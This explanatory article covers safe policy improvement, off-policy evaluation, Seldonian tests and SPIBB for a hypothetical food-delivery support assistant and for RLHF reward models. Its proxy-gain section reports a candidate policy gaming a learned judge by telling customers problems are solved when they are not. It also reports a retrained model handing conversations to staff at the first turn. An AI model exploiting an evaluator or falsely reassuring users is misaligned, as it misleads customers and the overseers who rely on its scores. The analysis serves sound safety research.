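# Safe policy improvement and constrained offline-to-online reinforcement learning when the reward is a learned evaluator

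## What a safe policy update promises

Reinforcement learning trains a system to act using numerical rewards. Safe policy improvement is the branch that seeks a guarantee, before a new decision rule (or policy) replaces the one in use, that the new rule is very unlikely to do worse. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, name crop management and clinical tests as cases where this matters, because the outcome of a treatment can take years to appear and a bad update can stay in use all that time. The classical guarantees treat the rewards in the data as correct. For language models, the reward often comes from a second learned model that stands in for human judgement, and a guarantee about that model's scores is weaker than a guarantee about the quality people wanted.

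Suppose an assistant answers customers of a food-delivery service, and its owner retrains it from its logs. A customer writes that an order has not arrived. The state is the information the next step may depend on, which here includes the conversation so far, the order record and the refund rules in force. The assistant's actions include looking up the order, replying, issuing a refund and handing the conversation to a person. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens or whole responses. Suppose also that the assistant earns a reward of 1 at the moment the problem is solved and 0 otherwise.

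The return of a conversation is the discounted sum of its rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, an immediate solution is worth 1 and a solution ten steps later is worth about 0.60. Researchers often translate γ into a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which here is 20. The value of a policy is its expected return, averaged over the customers who write in, the policy's random choices and how the world responds. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the formal model that combines the states, actions, rewards and discount factor with the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The baseline is the policy already in use, and the candidate is a newly trained policy not yet accepted.

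### Learning from logs and learning live

Offline training, also called batch training, uses a fixed record of past interactions, without the learner interacting with the environment. In online training, the learner acts in the environment and learns from the results. Offline-to-online training starts from that kind of record and then continues online.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows why the live phase is useful, using a real assistant of this kind at Keeta, a food-delivery platform of the Chinese company Meituan. The team first trained an open-weight model on the logs of the proprietary model then in service. This training raised the share of simulated cases the model completed from 79.0% to 93.0%. But inspectors confirmed errors in 6.42% of its simulated conversations, compared with 5.59% before this training and 4.60% for the proprietary model. The paper attributes this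 to coverage, meaning how well the logs include the behaviour the new policy produces, because some failures emerge only once a model meets the situations that its own actions create. Five rounds of updates from the model's own failures reduced the error rate to 1.97%.

Live data also arrive sooner. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two pipelines at Airbnb. The older one turned production logs into training labels and took three months per update. In the newer one, 40 support staff marked their preferred reply while serving customers, and each update took weeks. Both companies alternate between collecting a batch and training on it, so "online" here means a sequence of batches, each gathered under a more recent policy. Laroche and colleagues distinguish this setting from their own, in which the learner only ever gets one dataset.

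### RLHF as a one-step case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits the same framework. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The state is a prompt x and the action is a whole response y. The episode ends after that one action, so there is no discounting and the return equals the reward.

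The reward model is usually a Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. People see two responses to one prompt and choose between them, and the model gives the probability of their choice as

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have the same score, each is equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training picks the scores r that make the recorded choices most likely. Because the formula uses only the gap, adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions, so preference data can determine the differences between those scores but not their absolute level.

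The last step maximises the expected score minus a penalty:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(candidate ‖ reference).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the candidate to its probability under the reference, taken over the candidate's own responses. The coefficient β sets how strongly moving away from the reference is penalized. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard recipe in which the reference is typically the model from the first step, which need not be the policy in production. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty as a way of staying close to the training distribution, because the reward model learned from responses that the starting model wrote and its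 scores are less trustworthy on other responses. The penalty alone does not specify a tolerance or a failure probability.

An evaluator, such as a reward model, is a learned model that scores behaviour in place of the true reward. Its score is a proxy reward. Operators would prefer to do without an evaluator, but the true reward can be hard to measure. In the Meituan deployment, the aim is customer satisfaction. Jiang and colleagues point out that customers never rate most conversations, that ratings come only at the end, and that courier delays and the food also affect them. Nobody can compute a rating for a simulated conversation. Jiang and colleagues therefore decided against training on an outcome reward, and kept learned judges for inspection.

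### Three promises under one word

Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning an overloaded term. At least three promises go by the name.

Safe policy improvement in the strict sense is a comparison. Write b for the baseline, c for the candidate and V for true value. The promise is

Pr( V(c) ≥ V(b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is the tolerance, the loss the operator will put up with, and δ is the failure probability. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states it in practically this form. Methods differ over what the probability refers to. For some it covers the datasets that the baseline might have produced. Laroche and colleagues instead take the one dataset in hand and let the probability range over the environments that remain plausible given it.

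A method that never changes the baseline policy can never make it worse, so a safety guarantee is of little use without evidence that the method sometimes finds improvements. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports both a mistake rate (the share of runs that return a policy worse than the baseline) and an improvement rate (the share that return a strictly better one). In more than 2,000 runs on synthetic data, its method kept the mistake rate at or below 5%.

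A limit on expected cost is a different guarantee that needs no baseline. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the designers define a cost, such as harm to the customer, and maximise reward while keeping the average cost under a fixed level. Chittepu and colleagues attach a failure probability to this limit. Because the limit applies to an average, 999 conversations at cost −1 can offset one at +500 and still meet a limit of zero. Safety does not guarantee usefulness either. Jiang and colleagues retrained their assistant with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and the new model handed customers to a person in the first turn. Inspectors confirmed errors in only 1.88% of its conversations, slightly fewer than for the version the team deployed, but it passed just 15.1% of the simulated cases.

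A safe update can also promise no unsafe behaviour during training itself. A learner can issue wrongful refunds to thousands of customers during training and still end with a policy that satisfies the other two conditions. Purely offline training meets this condition automatically, because the policy takes no actions in the world until release. Live training needs an extra safeguard, such as a shield, which blocks or replaces actions judged unsafe before the system carries them out. The promises can be combined, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses shields together with the comparison against a baseline.

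Practitioners combine them more loosely. The replacement criterion of Jiang and colleagues requires quality within a tolerance of the incumbent's, no higher rate of hard violations, and a lower serving cost, separately for every set of business rules in force. This sets a tolerance ζ but no failure probability δ. The gate they actually apply to each update is looser. The average of two offline scores must not fall below the deployed version's, and a live comparison and human approval follow. A gain on one score can therefore offset a loss on the other, and the offline scores have no confidence intervals.

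### Proxy gain and true gain

In the setting of Laroche and colleagues, the dataset contains rewards from the environment. Estimates then differ from the truth because of sampling error, the gap between an average over finite data and its expected value, which shrinks as the data grow. If a learned judge supplies the rewards instead, the same mathematics holds, with the judge's score in place of V.

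Write S(π) for the judge's expected score under a policy π, and define evaluator error as e(π) = S(π) − V(π). Then V(π) = S(π) − e(π) for each policy, and subtracting one policy from the other gives

V(c) − V(b) = [ S(c) − S(b) ] − [ e(c) − e(b) ].

The true gain equals the proxy gain minus the change in evaluator error. This holds exactly, whatever the judge is like. Suppose the assistant's two versions have these values:

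| | True value V | Expected judge score S | Evaluator error e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Candidate | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Change | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.20 |

The operator sees only judge scores and uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent values in a fixed range. For n scores between 0 and 1, the expected score lies more than √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) below the observed average with probability at most δ, and the same holds above it. With 10,000 scored conversations per policy and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.012. If the observed averages are 0.55 for the baseline and 0.70 for the candidate, the baseline's expected score is at most 0.562 and the candidate's is at least 0.688. The operator can therefore certify a gain of at least 0.126 in expected judge score. Each bound fails with probability at most 5%, so both hold with probability at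 least 90%. An operator who wants 95% for the pair can allow 2.5% for each and still certify a gain of 0.123. The calculation is correct for judge scores, but customers are worse off by 0.05, which breaks a promise with ζ = 0.02.

More data make matters worse:

| Scores per policy | Half-width for each mean | Certified gain in judge score | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | none (bound at −0.095) | −0.05 |
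| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.073 | −0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.126 | −0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.148 | −0.05 |

With 100 conversations, the operator would have correctly kept the baseline. At around 270, the test starts to accept the candidate, and every further score from the same judge increases confidence in the wrong conclusion. The example is generous because it assumes the operator has fresh conversations from the candidate, which the baseline's logs do not contain. Only information from outside the judge can reveal the change in error, such as oracle labels, which are expensive but trusted judgements of single outputs.

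Something like this may have happened at Meituan. Between the first and second versions of the assistant, the combined offline score rose from 93.29 to 94.39, while live satisfaction went from 4.57 points below the incumbent to 8.02 points below. There were few ratings in those weeks, so the drop may be noise. In each of the four later updates, the offline score and live satisfaction relative to the incumbent both improved. The case is a warning at most, but an operator who looked only at the offline score could not have noticed the drop.

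An inaccurate judge can still rank two policies correctly. If it overestimates the reward of both by 0.2, the errors cancel and the proxy gain equals the true gain. The proxy gain is wrong only when the judge's error differs between the policies. In the one-step case, this difference is the sum, over all responses, of the change in each response's probability times the judge's error on it, so errors on responses whose probability stays the same have no effect. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) applies this idea to training dynamics. Under policy-gradient methods, a response whose proxy reward is below the policy's starting average generally does not gain probability, so an error in its score usually does not hinder the rise in true reward, unless the response is actually among the best. Overestimates near the top are more dangerous because training moves probability towards those responses,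 and experiments show that policies find and exploit such errors.

Cancellation does not help with a cost limit, which applies to the expected cost of a single policy. The evaluator's whole error on the candidate therefore counts, not just the change in error from the baseline. The theorem of Chittepu and colleagues bounds the expected score of their learned cost model, and they used the same model to measure harm in the 30 trials in which they observed no failure. They trained it on plain Bradley-Terry comparisons, without the extra terms that an earlier method, Safe RLHF, used to push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down. Adding a constant to every score leaves Bradley-Terry predictions unchanged, so the comparisons alone do not determine where zero lies, and a limit set at zero is to that extent arbitrary. In a separate check on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged their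 model's response more harmless in 46 cases and the Safe RLHF model's in 29. This is some evidence of real progress, though GPT-4 is also a learned judge with its own error.

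## Testing a candidate policy on logged data before release

Before release, the delivery assistant's real customers have only talked to the baseline, so the operator has to assess the candidate from the baseline's logs. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, or high-confidence off-policy evaluation when the output is a lower bound that holds with a chosen probability. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a release procedure on such a bound:

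1. Put one fifth of the logged conversations in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Choose a single candidate using only the training set.
3. Estimate the candidate's value on the test set by reweighting the baseline's conversations.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound on that value.
5. Release the candidate if the bound reaches a required level, usually the baseline's value. Otherwise keep the baseline.

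### Reweighting the baseline's conversations

The importance ratio of an action is its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the baseline. For a whole conversation, the weight w is the product of the ratios at every step:

w = [ c(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁) ] × … × [ c(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T) ].

The operator estimates the candidate's value by averaging X = w · R over the test set. R is the conversation's return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w is the conversation's probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the baseline. A conversation that the candidate would produce twice as often as the baseline therefore counts double. Customers react to what the assistant does, not to which policy chose it, so their behaviour cancels out of the ratio. The operator therefore doesn't need a model of the customers, but does need the probability that the baseline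 gave to each logged action.

In the earlier example, the judge scores were 0.55 for the baseline and 0.70 for the candidate. Suppose, in the one-step case, that ordinary replies score 0.5125 and replies that assure the customer the problem is solved score 0.8875. The baseline writes the reassuring kind 10% of the time and the candidate 50%, so the ratios of candidate to baseline probability are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for reassuring replies and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for ordinary ones. With these weights, the reassuring replies in the baseline's logs contribute 0.1 × 5 × 0.8875 ≈ 0.444 to the average and the ordinary ones 0.9 × 0.556 × 0.5125 ≈ 0.256. The sum is 0.70, the candidate's expected score, calculated without any replies from the candidate. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses this one-step form and warns that the estimate has high variance when the logging probabilities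 are small.

The estimate is correct on average if the baseline sometimes takes every action the candidate might take. If the baseline never takes some of those actions, the logs contain no conversations that include them, and the estimate counts the returns from those conversations as zero. When returns are never negative, this makes the estimate too low, which errs on the side of caution. An estimate of harm made the same way would also be too low, which would make the operator more likely to release a harmful policy.

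### From an estimate to a lower bound

A few very large values of X can dominate the average. The concentration inequality from a companion paper, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, deals with them by capping each value at some level h. Write Y = min(X, h), let Ȳ be the average of n such values and s their standard deviation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate's value is at least

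Ȳ − s · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7h · ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) ).

Capping can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid for any cap chosen in advance. A lower cap discards more value but reduces the last term. Thomas and colleagues choose the cap, h, using one twentieth of the values and compute the bound from the rest.

In the two-reply example, suppose h = 5, δ = 0.05, and the observed average equals its expected value. With 1,000 logged replies, the lower bound is about 0.55, which only just matches the baseline's expected score. With 10,000 replies, the bound is 0.66 and the candidate passes easily.

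This inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so its bound is loose. Student's t-test assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, while the bootstrap resamples the data many times to estimate how much the average varies. Both usually give tighter bounds, but their failure rate can exceed δ. Thomas and colleagues compared the three methods on a skewed distribution, similar to that of importance-weighted returns, with a nominal failure rate of 5% and 100,000 trials for each sample size from 20 to 2,000. The concentration inequality never failed, and the bootstrap failed about 5% of the time at all sample sizes. The t-test failed less often in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones. Laroche and colleagues chose the t-test because they found the concentration inequality too conservative and the bootstrap too slow. *Diverse Exploration for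 Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) also uses the t-test.

The baseline's value is also uncertain. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set the required level to an estimate of the initial policy's performance and left the estimate's sampling error out of the bound. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) does much the same, comparing a bootstrap lower bound for the candidate with a point estimate for the current policy. If that point estimate is too low, a slightly worse candidate can pass. Using an upper confidence bound on the baseline's value would account for this error but require more data.

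### Why long conversations defeat the estimator

Suppose that at every step the baseline picks one of two actions with equal probability, and the candidate picks the first with probability 0.75. The ratio of the candidate's probability to the baseline's is then 1.5 for the first action and 0.5 for the second. These ratios multiply over the steps of a conversation. After 20 steps, a conversation made up entirely of the candidate's preferred actions has a weight of 1.5^20, or about 3,300, and it appears about once in a million logged conversations. A conversation with ten actions of each kind has a weight of 0.06.

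The expected weight is still 1, but 62% of it comes from the 2% of conversations in which the baseline chose the preferred action at least 15 times. The estimate is too low if the log contains too few of these conversations, and it can be far too high if the log contains one conversation with an extreme weight. If half of all conversations succeed whatever the assistant does, the standard error from 10,000 logged conversations is about 0.066, compared with 0.005 from 10,000 fresh conversations with the candidate.

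The effect on the bound is even greater. With the cap at 3,300, its last term alone is above 0.1 unless the test set has more than 280,000 conversations. Lowering the cap to 10 removes this problem, but a candidate that solved every case would then have an expected estimate of only 0.59.

A candidate closer to the baseline is easier to test. Thomas and colleagues offer a version that searches only among mixtures of the baseline and a new policy, choosing the proportions by cross-validation on the training set. If the mixture in the example follows the new policy 20% of the time at each step, the ratio of 1.5 falls to 1.1, and the product of 20 such ratios is 6.7. But the mixture also captures less of any improvement the new policy offers.

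### What better estimators fix

Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to its own step, because later actions cannot affect it. If each ratio is at most 1.5, a reward at step 5 has a weight of at most 1.5^5 ≈ 7.6. The estimate remains unbiased. This doesn't reduce the weights for an assistant that receives its only reward at the end of a long conversation, because that reward is still multiplied by every ratio.

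Self-normalised importance sampling divides the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of the number of conversations:

estimate = Σ wR / Σ w.

The result always lies within the range of the observed returns, so a single weight of 3,300 can no longer produce an estimated success rate of 30. It can still make the estimate almost equal to the return of one conversation. The estimate is also biased in finite samples, and the concentration inequality no longer applies directly because it needs an average of independent terms. Thomas and colleagues use this estimator to rank candidates during training and keep ordinary weighting for the safety test.

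A doubly robust estimator adds a model that predicts the reward of each action. Write q(x, a) for the prediction and q̄(x) for its average over the actions the candidate would take in state x. In the one-step case, each logged reply contributes

q̄(x) + w · ( R − q(x, a) ).

The weight now multiplies only the prediction error. If the model predicts 0.9 for reassuring replies and 0.5 for ordinary ones, q̄ is 0.7. A logged reassuring reply then contributes 0.64 and an ordinary one 0.71, compared with 4.44 and 0.28 under plain weighting. Both methods average 0.70, but the doubly robust terms hardly vary. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the logged probabilities or the model's predictions are right. For longer conversations, it applies the same correction at every step, working backwards from the end.

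The gain is limited when outcomes are unpredictable. If the reward were 1 for a solved problem and 0 otherwise, a reassuring reply that failed would contribute 0.7 + 5 × (0 − 0.9) = −3.8. No model can predict a random outcome exactly, and the weight of 5 still multiplies the prediction error. Negative terms also violate the capped bound's assumption that values are at least zero.

Published comparisons disagree on how much doubly robust weighting improves on plain weighting. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports much larger policy improvements with the doubly robust method in Mountain Car, a simulated task where an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. With plain weighting, policies that differed much from the baseline could not be accepted. Laroche and colleagues tried whole-trajectory, per-step and doubly robust weighting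 on a small grid world and found that all three performed about the same. The benefit depends on how well a model can predict returns, so neither result establishes how much the method would help with conversations. None of these estimators provides information about actions the baseline never took.

### Why the test data must not choose the candidate

The bound holds for a policy fixed before anyone looks at the test set. If an operator tests two candidates on the same data and releases whichever passes, each test can wrongly pass a bad policy with probability δ. The chance of at least one wrong pass can then be as high as 2δ. If 100 bad candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing (δ = 0.05), at least one would pass 99.4% of the time. The selected candidate often wins because the test set happens to favor it, which also raises its lower bound.

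An operator who fixes a short list of candidates in advance can divide δ among them. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) notes that the error margin then grows slowly, with √( ln(N/δ) / n ) for N candidates. With 10,000 scores, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.012 for one candidate and 0.022 for a thousand. But training a neural network searches a continuous space of policies, so δ cannot simply be divided among them. A held-out test set works regardless of the size of the search, provided that none of its data influenced the choice of policy.

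The choice of candidate policy can take the test into account as long as it uses only the training data. Thomas and colleagues use the training set to predict the lower bound a policy would get on the test set. Among the policies they expect to pass, they choose the one with the highest estimated value. If they expect none to pass, they choose the one with the highest predicted bound. An operator who sees the candidate fail, adjusts it and tests again on the same data is using test data to choose the policy, which breaks the rule even if each test is done correctly. The chance of at least one bad acceptance can also grow over separate rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, gives it as at most kδ over k rounds, correcting the original paper's 2δ.

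### The Seldonian framework

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, generalised the release test to any behaviour a user can measure. They named the framework after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably, and a failure probability δ. A learning algorithm A, which takes a dataset D and returns a policy, is Seldonian if

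Pr( g(A(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Setting g(π) = V(b) − V(π) recovers the comparison with the baseline. A user can also impose several constraints, each with its own δ. An algorithm that relies on an approximation such as the t-test is only "quasi-Seldonian".

When the data do not support any policy with enough confidence, the algorithm returns "no solution found". This answer is acceptable by definition in the framework, which makes sense if a baseline can stay in service but not if someone needs a new decision rule immediately.

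The probability in the definition is over datasets, since any particular policy either violates the constraint or does not. If a team repeated the whole process on many independent datasets, at most a fraction δ of the runs would end with an unacceptable policy. The share of *released* policies that are unacceptable can be higher than δ. For example, if a training method only ever produces candidates worse than the baseline and δ = 0.05, as many as 50 of every 1,000 runs may release a policy, and all of those released policies would be unacceptable.

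Their reinforcement-learning experiment adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. Two parameters determine the dose before each meal, and the baseline draws a new pair at random each day from a range set by a physician. The team compared 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original. Because the baseline draws only once a day, the importance ratio does not multiply over meals. It is 4 for a day whose parameters fall inside the narrower range and 0 for any other day. In effect, the test compares the days inside each range with all the days. The team split δ across the 27 candidates instead of holding out data, and used an upper bound for the baseline.

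The constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more common. Across 200 trials at each data size, the algorithm never violated it, whereas an otherwise similar algorithm without the constraint often did when data were scarce. The team reduced the variance of its estimates by using a simulator set up for a different patient as the predictive model. This worked even though the best doses for that model would often have caused dangerously low blood sugar in the actual subject. However, the new policies increased the time spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not cover.

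### How often the test returns nothing

With little data, the usual outcome is no change.

| Experiment | Bound | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Concentration inequality | 50 trajectories | No change in any of 100 trials |
| Mountain Car, mixtures with the baseline | Concentration inequality | 400 trajectories | Improvement |
| Mountain Car | Concentration inequality | 900 trajectories | Improvement |
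| Mountain Car | All three methods | 5,000 trajectories | Optimal policy |
| Insulin dosing | t-test | About 1 month | New policy in some trials |
| Insulin dosing | t-test | About 75 days | New policy in many trials |
| Insulin dosing | t-test | 5 months | New policy in all 200 trials |

The bootstrap needed much less data than the concentration inequality. In the 2015 experiments, Thomas and colleagues found improvements with as few as 50 trajectories, using a version that releases policies in stages and reuses its test data. The observed error rate was under 0.6% in Mountain Car and zero in both a grid world and a digital-marketing simulation built from a large company's data, though the marketing result rests on only 10 trials. These rates are far below the permitted 5%, which means the test was rejecting good candidates that a tighter bound would have accepted.

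Laroche and colleagues compared their own method with one that tests a candidate policy on logged data. On their grid world, with 10 to 10,000 trajectories, the test gave the best compromise between average and worst-case performance at δ = 0.9. That setting provides only 10% confidence, which is too low to be a meaningful guarantee. They also used the test set to choose among mixtures of the new policy and the baseline, which weakens the guarantee further. A different safe method, which plans for the worst environment consistent with the data, always returned the baseline when it had fewer than 50,000 trajectories.

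These are small problems with short episodes or few choices. A customer-service assistant that writes long replies over many turns can differ from its baseline in far more ways, and the number of logged conversations needed to test it can grow exponentially with their length. Chittepu and colleagues adapt the Seldonian test to language models and avoid importance weights by sampling new responses from the candidate to held-out prompts. This is possible when a learned model can score the responses immediately.

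### What the test certifies when a judge supplied the rewards

Suppose the logged rewards are scores from a learned judge that stays fixed. If the bound is valid and the operator accounts for uncertainty in the baseline, the test certifies that

Pr( the operator releases c, and S(c) < S(b) − ζ ) ≤ δ,

where S is the judge's expected score. This also assumes that future customers resemble those in the log. The statement contains no V. To conclude anything about true value, the operator needs a separate limit on how much the evaluator error grows. If e(c) − e(b) is at most E, the same test supports a true loss of no more than ζ + E.

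The one-step rule for the change in evaluator error extends to whole conversations through the importance weights. Let ε be the judge's error on a logged conversation, meaning its score minus the true return. Since the weights average 1 under the baseline,

e(c) − e(b) = average of (w − 1) · ε = Cov(w, ε).

Errors that are uncorrelated with the weights cancel, but training on the judge's scores tends to make the correlation positive.

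In the two-reply example, suppose the judge scores ordinary replies correctly but overrates reassuring ones by 0.5, since some of those customers still have no food. The error then affects exactly the replies with a weight of 5. Moving from the baseline to the candidate raises the evaluator error from 0.05 to 0.25 and lowers the true value from 0.50 to 0.45, as in the earlier table. With 10,000 logged replies, the test still certifies a gain of about 0.11 in judge score over the baseline's 0.55. Holding out the test data does not help, because the same judge scored both parts of the log.

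## Copying the baseline where data are scarce

The release test accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole. Suppose the delivery assistant's logs contain 50,000 conversations about late orders and 12 about allergic reactions. The operator has enough data to change how the assistant handles late orders but too little to change how it handles allergic reactions, and the test cannot accept one change and reject the other. Another family of methods applies caution during training, producing a policy that departs from the baseline in situations where the logs contain enough data and copies it elsewhere.

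### The percentile criterion

Logs never identify the environment exactly, so many MDPs remain plausible. The percentile criterion asks for the policy with the highest average value over these MDPs, subject to

Pr( V_M(c) ≥ V_M(b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where M is an environment drawn from the plausible ones and V_M is value in that environment. Averaging over every plausible MDP is intractable, so Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, work with a worst case instead. They estimate a model M̂ from the logs, in which the chance of moving from one state to another after an action is the share of logged visits that did so. An error function e(x, a) limits how far the true chances can be from the estimates for action a in state x. It shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. The set Ξ contains every environment within these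 limits, and the true one belongs to it with probability at least 1 − δ. The method then looks for

max over c of min over M in Ξ of [ V_M(c) − V_M(b) ].

Copying the baseline scores exactly zero, so the best solution cannot be worse than the baseline if the true environment is in Ξ.

The criterion subtracts the baseline's return from the candidate's within the same environment, so it is less conservative than comparing the candidate's worst case with the baseline's best. In an example from the paper, both policies pass through a state with an uncertain outcome. Depending on that outcome, the candidate's return is −9 or 11 and the baseline's is −10 or 10. The candidate is better by 1 either way, but a test that compares its worst case (−9) with the baseline's best (10) rejects it.

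The best policy may also have to randomise. Suppose one action gains 1 over the baseline in one plausible environment and nothing in another, while a second action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability gives an average gain of ½ in either environment.

This precision makes the problem hard to solve. In ordinary worst-case planning with limits of this kind, an algorithm can pick the worst outcome for each action separately. Here, an outcome that hurts the candidate may also hurt the baseline, so the choices for different actions affect one another across the whole problem. Petrik and colleagues prove that even checking one fixed candidate is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it for every problem in time polynomial in the problem's size.

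Their approximation treats the outcomes of the baseline's own actions as exactly known, because the logs usually cover those actions well. In a simulated grid of customers using a website, it reliably improved on the baseline even with few samples. With that little data, planning on the estimated model alone could do far worse than the baseline. Laroche and colleagues object that the assumption only suits a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state. If the baseline has some chance of taking every action in each state, the approximation treats the entire model as exact and becomes the same as planning on the estimated model alone.

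### One step of SPIBB

Laroche and colleagues give up the exact optimum for an algorithm that runs about as fast as ordinary planning. SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, works as follows:

1. Count how often each state-action pair appears in the logs.
2. Put every pair with fewer than N∧ visits in the bootstrapped set. (The name has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap.)
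3. In the estimated model, compute the value of each action under the current policy.
4. In each state, give every bootstrapped action its baseline probability, and give all the remaining probability to the best of the other actions. This is the greedy projection.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

The loop converges to the policy with the highest value in the estimated model among those that copy the baseline on the bootstrapped set.

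The paper illustrates step 4 with a state that has four actions. Here are its values and probabilities, with invented labels for the delivery assistant and visit counts that fit a state logged 40 times and a threshold of 10:

| Action | Visits | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | "Only lower" variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologise | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask for the order number | 16 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
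| Look up the order | 12 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Offer a voucher | 8 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Apologising and offering a voucher have counts below the threshold, so SPIBB keeps the baseline's probabilities for them. The baseline split the remaining 0.7 probability between the two familiar actions, and SPIBB gives all of it to the better one. This raises the average estimated value from 2.6 to 3.0. Ordinary planning would always offer the voucher, because its estimated value is 4, but that estimate is based on eight visits.

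The variant in the last column may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. It drops the apology and reaches 3.2. It has no safety theorem, since four unlucky visits can make a good action look bad, but it was still both safer and better than the version with the theorem in most of the paper's experiments. Laroche and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, because a sensible baseline takes better actions more often, so the actions it rarely takes are worse on average. When they collected data with a random policy instead, the variant did slightly worse than the version with the theorem.

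### The theorem and the count it needs

With probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy loses at most

ζ = ( 4V_max / (1 − γ) ) · √( (2/N∧) · ln( 2|X||A| · 2^|X| / δ ) ) − [ V_M̂(c) − V_M̂(b) ]

against the baseline. V_max is the largest absolute value a return can have, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The bracket is the policy's gain in the estimated model, which offsets part of the possible error. The paper's main text prints the logarithm outside the square root, but the proof in its appendix has it inside, as do later papers that restate the theorem.

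The proof treats each well-known action as the start of a longer move, which consists of taking the action and then following the baseline through any rare actions until the next free choice. Because the baseline generated the logs, they already contain outcomes of such moves, so the proof doesn't need a separate accurate estimate for each rare action. This step fails if another policy collected the data. In the experiment with randomly collected data, SPIBB was not completely safe with 20 trajectories or fewer and a threshold of 10 or less.

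If every pair in the problem had enough visits, copying would be unnecessary, because the best policy in the estimated model would itself be safe. The paper gives the sufficient count as

N∧ = 8V_max² / ( ζ²(1 − γ)² ) · ln( 2|X||A| · 2^|X| / δ ).

For a five-by-five grid with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 8 / (0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6. Each state-action pair therefore needs about 8.2 million visits, or 820 million logged steps if they are spread evenly over the 100 pairs. Much of this comes from the planning horizon, since 1/(1 − γ)² contributes a factor of 400. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) instead rearrange SPIBB's theorem, ignoring any estimated gain, and get a count four times as large, or about 33 million visits per pair here.

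The experiments use thresholds of roughly 5 to 20. At N∧ = 20, the first term of the theorem's bound is 128, in a task where the worst possible loss is 1. The term falls below 1 only at about 328,000 visits per pair. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee at the thresholds people use, and the evidence for SPIBB's safety comes from experiments. Wienhöft and colleagues report that researchers across the field treat the required count as a setting to tune because its theoretical value is too large to use.

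### What the experiments found

Laroche and colleagues run their main test on a grid with these dimensions. An agent moves from one corner to the opposite one and earns 1 on arrival. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, to each side 10%, and backwards 5%. The baseline's value is 0.4 and the best possible value is 0.6. They drew 100,000 datasets at each size from 10 to 10,000 trajectories, used every method to train a policy on each dataset, and measured the policies in the true environment. They report the mean over all runs and the mean over the worst 1%.

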